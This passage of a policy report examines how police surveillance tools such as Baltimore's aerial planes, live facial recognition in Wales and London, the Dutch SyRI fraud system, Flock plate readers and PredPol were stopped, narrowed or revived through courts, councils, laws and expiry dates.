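In June 2021 the full appeals court reversed that decision by 8 votes to 7. It relied on *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain the record of a phone's past locations. The majority reasoned that people's movements are so habitual that weeks of daytime images would often reveal which person a dot represented, especially alongside other police data. It cited a study of about 1.5 million phone users in which four random location points identified 95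 percent of them. Using the stored images was therefore a search, and the police needed a warrant.

This reasoning applies well to gradual expansion because the test is what the combined records reveal, not whether each photograph is harmless. The auditors who wanted a warrant rule for Seattle's camera network made a similar argument. But the ruling binds federal courts only in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas.

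The ruling also came too late to ground the planes, which had stopped flying almost eight months earlier when the pilot program ended. The program's results were mixed, and a new mayor who opposed it took office that December. The city then deleted about 86 percent of the images, ended the contract and asked the court to dismiss the case. The judges refused, partly because the police still had images and reports from about 200 criminal cases. When they asked whether the program could restart, the city answered, "Not under this Mayor." The judges pointed out that the police commissioner had called himself skeptical of the planes two months before announcing their return. Their ruling created a legal obstacle for any future mayor who wants to restart the program.

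### Face recognition in South Wales and London

South Wales Police began trials of live facial recognition in May 2017. Over about 50 deployments, the cameras may have scanned 500,000 faces and compared them with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near the cameras twice, challenged their use in court. He lost in 2019 but won on appeal in August 2020, more than three years after the trials began.

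In *Bridges v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found three faults in the force's use of live facial recognition. First, the rules gave officers no clear guidance on where to use the cameras or whom to put on a watchlist, so the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. Second, the police wrongly assumed in their data protection impact assessment that the scanning did not infringe the right to privacy. Third, they failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges rejected the claim that the scanning was disproportionate, because its potential benefits were great and its effect on the claimant was minor.

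The police could fix all three faults without giving up the technology. The Court of Appeal declared their use of it unlawful but did not ban further use, and the police did not appeal. They paused, then resumed trials in March 2022. In *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology*, Jacques (2022) quoted a senior officer as saying that nothing in the judgment "fundamentally undermined" the use of face recognition. The police returned to regular use in April 2023, after the National Physical Laboratory found that the software could run without bias at certain settings, according to ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras after report finds* (2023). The campaign group Big Brother Watch replied that police should not use software that discriminates at other settings.

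London's police later wrote the kind of rules that South Wales had lacked. Their 2024 policy allows live face recognition at crime hotspots, in protective security operations, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. Police had stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after the software matched him to a picture of his brother. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy, arguing that it still let officers use the cameras across large parts of London.

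In April 2026 the High Court of Justice upheld the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), because the policy set criteria for places and watchlists and required senior officers to approve deployments. The court refused to consider expert reports on how much of London the policy could cover and how well the cameras worked, because the claim concerned only whether the rules prevented arbitrary decisions. Thompson and Carlo had not argued that the policy was disproportionate. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that they planned to appeal.

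The 2020 ruling delayed one police force for less than three years and led to better rules, which made a larger deployment easier to defend. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* promised a specific law and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using such tools. The same announcement mentioned £11 million to triple the number of face recognition vans. It attributed 173 arrests in about six months to fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, and cited a 10.5 percent fall in crime there, but gave no figures for similar areas without the cameras.

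### The Dutch fraud-detection system

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) linked records from Dutch tax, benefits and other agencies and flagged people who might be committing fraud. Officials had developed the method long before it had its own legal basis, which took effect in January 2014. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes a 2005 project that used water consumption to check the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. Between 2008 and 2014, officials used SyRI or its precursors in 22 projects. Civil society groups sued in March 2018 and won in February 2020, six years after the law took effect and about twelve years after the first of the 22 projects.

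The court relied on the same right to private life as the judges in the Welsh case, but on a different part of the test, which asks whether the law struck a fair balance between catching fraud and protecting privacy. Officials had used the software only in so-called problem neighbourhoods. The government would not reveal the risk model or indicators, so the court couldn't check how the software picked people or whether it was biased against poor and immigrant residents.

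The law also let officials link almost any personal data. The court found it "hard to imagine" personal data that SyRI could not process (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021, *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*). No independent body reviewed a project before it began, and the committee that advised the minister represented agencies with an interest in finding fraud. The court declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect, a stronger remedy than Bridges obtained.

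In response, the employment agency began reviewing its own software, and many municipal councils questioned similar local systems, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*. But Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* found that the government had quietly kept using a slightly adapted SyRI in dozens of low-income neighbourhoods. One risk indicator was being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust*, the government eventually halted all its neighbourhood projects against benefits fraud after months of reporting on them. The court had removed the legal basis for one system, but it took journalists to discover that agencies were still exchanging the data.

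Meanwhile the government proposed a broader data-sharing law that critics called "Super SyRI". It took effect in March 2025 and covers four existing partnerships, which deal with issues including organised crime, money laundering and complex care cases. The Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) says the law sets strict conditions for sharing. The law is not aimed at welfare fraud. But the draft that Appelman and colleagues examined let the government add partnerships by decree, including ones on welfare, so a later expansion might not need a new act of parliament.

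### Face recognition bans

Even a ban, which leaves no list of permitted purposes to expand, can be reversed. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, with violent crime rising, the council replaced the ban with an ordinance that allows searches for certain violent crimes.

Live alerts from Project NOLA, the private camera network, bypassed even those looser rules until the police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025. Project NOLA kept its cameras and software. A month later, its face recognition spotted two men who had escaped from the city's jail, and Project NOLA alerted the state police, who are not bound by the city's ordinance. At the start of 2026, New Orleans was still relying on an ordinance written for searches by its own police and on a pause that a superintendent can lift.

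Officers in other cities have got around bans by asking other agencies to run searches for them. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported that police in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 face recognition searches from another department since their city's ban. San Francisco's police had asked other agencies for searches five times since 2019, and said that none had produced a match. San Francisco's ordinance already barred departments from using information obtained through face recognition, so the city needed checks on officers' requests to other agencies rather than tighter wording.

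Five known requests in about five years is very few for a large police department. The San Francisco ban probably prevented many more searches than it failed to stop, although reporters may not have documented every request.

### Cancelled plate reader contracts

The backlash against Flock produced the largest group of recent reversals. ABC 10News counted 20 places in 2025, of which some had removed the cameras and others had never installed them. The count predates the 2026 decisions in Mountain View and San Diego. Even so, 20 places is less than 1 percent of Flock's 7,000 police customers.

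Fear of immigration enforcement was a common reason for ending contracts with Flock. Lynnwood, Washington, ended its contract for this reason, according to the American Immigration Council. Evanston, Illinois, began to cancel its contract after the state found that Flock had given a federal border agency access to Illinois data. Some councils also stopped trusting Flock's account of who could search their cameras. Others, including Oakland's, weighed the same concerns and kept their contracts.

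License plate readers can stay in use after a city council votes against the contract. Denver's mayor kept them running after the council rejected an extension. In September 2025, Evanston sent Flock a cease-and-desist order because the company had reinstalled cameras it had removed.

A city can also leave Flock and keep using plate readers. San Diego's council leaders asked the police to look for other vendors in December 2025, and Los Angeles has since allowed a trial of Axon's readers. Changing vendors may give a city better controls or a more candid supplier, but it does little to limit immigration searches if the new system stores the same data and shares them as widely. ICE was already using another vendor's plate reader system, from Motorola, in 2019. San Diego's council went further than cancelling a contract when it voted in 2026 to withdraw its approval of plate readers, whoever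 supplies them.

### Why police dropped predictive software

Police gave up PredPol, the best-known predictive policing software, mainly because they could not show that it was worth the money. It used the type, place and time of past crimes to mark squares on a map, about 500 feet on each side, where officers should patrol during a shift. Los Angeles began testing it in 2011. A field trial there, published in 2015, found that patrols guided by PredPol reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent, but founders of the company co-wrote the study.

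The Los Angeles police department's inspector general reported in 2019 that inconsistent data made it impossible to tell whether PredPol, the department's predictive policing software, had reduced crime. The chief ended the program in April 2020, citing the pandemic's effect on the budget. Cost may not have been the only reason, since campaigners had argued for years that the software kept sending officers to the same Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Palo Alto, a smaller California city, had already dropped PredPol after three years because its police got no value from it.

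The news site The Markup later compared 23,631 of the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes people reported in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched. Patrols deterring the predicted crimes can't explain much of the mismatch, because a police captain said the department had hardly used the software.

The idea of directing patrols by software survived PredPol's closure. The company changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, whose gunshot detectors Chicago later switched off, hired its engineers and acquired some of its technology. SoundThinking already sold a patrol-planning tool, ResourceRouter. Prediction can also return as part of a larger package. Chula Vista's contract with Axon, for example, lists "predictive analytics" among the functions that its AI may include. If a department rejected PredPol over its price, that decision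 does not cover a similar feature that costs nothing extra.

### Washington's plate reader law

A state law can cover every police department at once, including those in cities whose councils showed no interest in the issue. Diamond (2026), in *House OKs regulations on license plate cameras*, reported that at least 80 cities, six counties and three tribal governments in Washington State had installed license plate readers by March 2026. The state had no law specifically governing them, although at least 23 other states had passed one since 2007, according to Government Technology.

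Concern about federal immigration agencies brought the issue of license plate readers to the legislature. Cities also wanted relief from the cost of answering many public records requests for plate data, according to the Association of Washington Cities' *Automated license plate reader bill passes, takes effect immediately* (2026). The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) passed the House 84 to 10 and the Senate 39 to 10, and took effect on March 30.

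The law limits plate readers in several ways:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Police may investigate felonies and gross misdemeanors, and look for stolen cars, people with arrest warrants, and missing or endangered people, with some exceptions |
| Forbidden uses | Immigration enforcement, and tracking protected health care or constitutionally protected activity |
| Place | No collecting data at or around health care facilities, places of worship, schools or courts |
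| Storage | Deletion after 21 days, unless police need the data as evidence |
| Sharing | Only in court proceedings |
| Private data | Police need a warrant to get plate data from a vendor |

*Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (Goldstein-Street, 2026) describes the rules on purpose, storage and sharing, and the American Immigration Council describes those on forbidden uses and private data. *Dems want cameras turned off*, a hostile commentary on the website of the local radio station Newstalk 870, lists the protected places.

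The limit on where cameras can be placed is the easiest to check, because anyone can see a camera outside a clinic. It also works regardless of the reason an officer enters for a search. But a camera a few streets away could still record many of the same cars, so the limit's value depends on the size of the protected area.

The storage limit is modest, cutting the history police can search by less than a third. The ACLU of Washington called 21 days a compromise, only slightly shorter than the 30 days that had been usual, according to the American Immigration Council. The sharing rule should matter more because it bars the kind of national access that the Border Patrol and out-of-state police had used to search Washington's cameras.

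West Seattle Blog's *Mayor orders license-plate readers turned off temporarily, and other surveillance decisions* (2026) reported that even before the governor signed the law, Seattle's mayor switched off the city's readers until they could comply with it. Agencies must also register their systems with the state's attorney general. According to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) System Registration*, the head of each agency certifies that the agency has a policy and a training process and that the system meets the law's requirements.

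That certificate is an agency's own statement, and outsiders may now find it harder to check. The law exempts plate reader footage from public disclosure, Government Technology reported. The exemption protects drivers by preventing people from requesting records of their movements. But researchers discovered the Border Patrol's searches by requesting logs. If agencies treat the logs as exempt too, the next breach could go unnoticed for longer.

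### Expiry dates

An expiry date can make a program easier to stop. Baltimore's planes flew under a six-month trial, and the city had to decide at the end whether to continue, so nobody had to assemble a majority to stop the flights. Austin's plate readers ended in a similar way in June 2025. The program was due to expire, staff withdrew the proposed extension before the council could vote on it, and the readers were switched off.

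An expiry date matters most when opinion is evenly divided. If a council of eight splits 4–4 over whether to keep cameras, the cameras stay unless their approval is expiring and needs a majority to renew it. In Los Angeles, the vote to block the trial of Axon's readers got nine votes, one short of the number needed. Those nine votes would have ended the trial if it had required a majority to go ahead.

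A scheduled evaluation is a weaker check than an expiry date on the authority to use a tool. Seattle scheduled two evaluations of its camera pilot and expanded the pilot before the first. San Diego's annual review, which ended the city's use of plate readers, comes closer to an expiry date. But the council unanimously approved 52 other police tools in one night, which suggests that renewal can also become a formality.

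Police can fairly object that a useful tool might lapse because a council ran out of time. A single short extension would deal with that. The rule also has to cover the data, since Baltimore kept about 14 percent of its images after the planes stopped flying and the contract ended.

### How quickly tools stopped, and which came back

| Case | What stopped or narrowed it | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
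| Baltimore's planes | End of the pilot and a new mayor, then a court | Six months of flights, almost 14 months to the ruling | The city ended the contract, and the ruling requires a warrant |
| South Wales face recognition | Court | Three years and three months from the first trial | Regular use returned after two years and eight months |
| SyRI | Court | Six years from the law | Similar projects continued until the government halted them |
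| New Orleans face alerts | Police superintendent | About two years | The private network kept its cameras |
| San Diego plate readers | Annual council vote | Just over three years from approval | Any return needs the council's approval |
| Los Angeles predictive software | Cost and weak evidence | About nine years | Other companies sell similar tools |
| Washington plate readers | State law | Years after many cities had installed them | In force since March 2026 |

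The courts offered residents a remedy when elected officials would not act, but Bridges and the groups that challenged SyRI needed about two years or more of litigation after the systems were already running. An official who controls the tool can stop it in a day, but a successor can restart it just as quickly. The more durable reversals changed the default, so San Diego's police now need a vote to bring plate readers back, and Baltimore's would need warrants to use images like those from the planes.

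The reason for stopping a program also affects what can return. South Wales Police lost its case because its rules were inadequate, so better rules were enough to bring the cameras back. Los Angeles dropped PredPol for financial reasons, so it could still adopt a cheaper product. The Baltimore ruling concerned what the police could learn about everyone in the city, which neither a new policy nor a lower price would change.

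### Reversals that make the news

These cases are a poor guide to how often expansions are stopped or reversed. Reporters cover a council that removes its cameras, but seldom one that renews them without debate. Looking only at the famous reversals makes delegation seem easier to undo than it usually is. A count of cancellations also misses cities that quietly resume a program or buy the same function from someone else.

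News coverage also misses refusals that may have prevented an expansion, such as a police chief turning down a free trial or a budget office asking what a tool is for and getting no good answer. These refusals could be more common than cancellations, and they disrupt a city much less because nobody depends on the tool yet. Only a study that followed every product vendors offered to a group of cities, including those the cities turned down, would capture them.

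Flock's camera network grew by almost half between 2025 and 2026, while cities were making headlines by leaving it. That growth is a rough measure, for one company, of how much expansion continued despite the departures.
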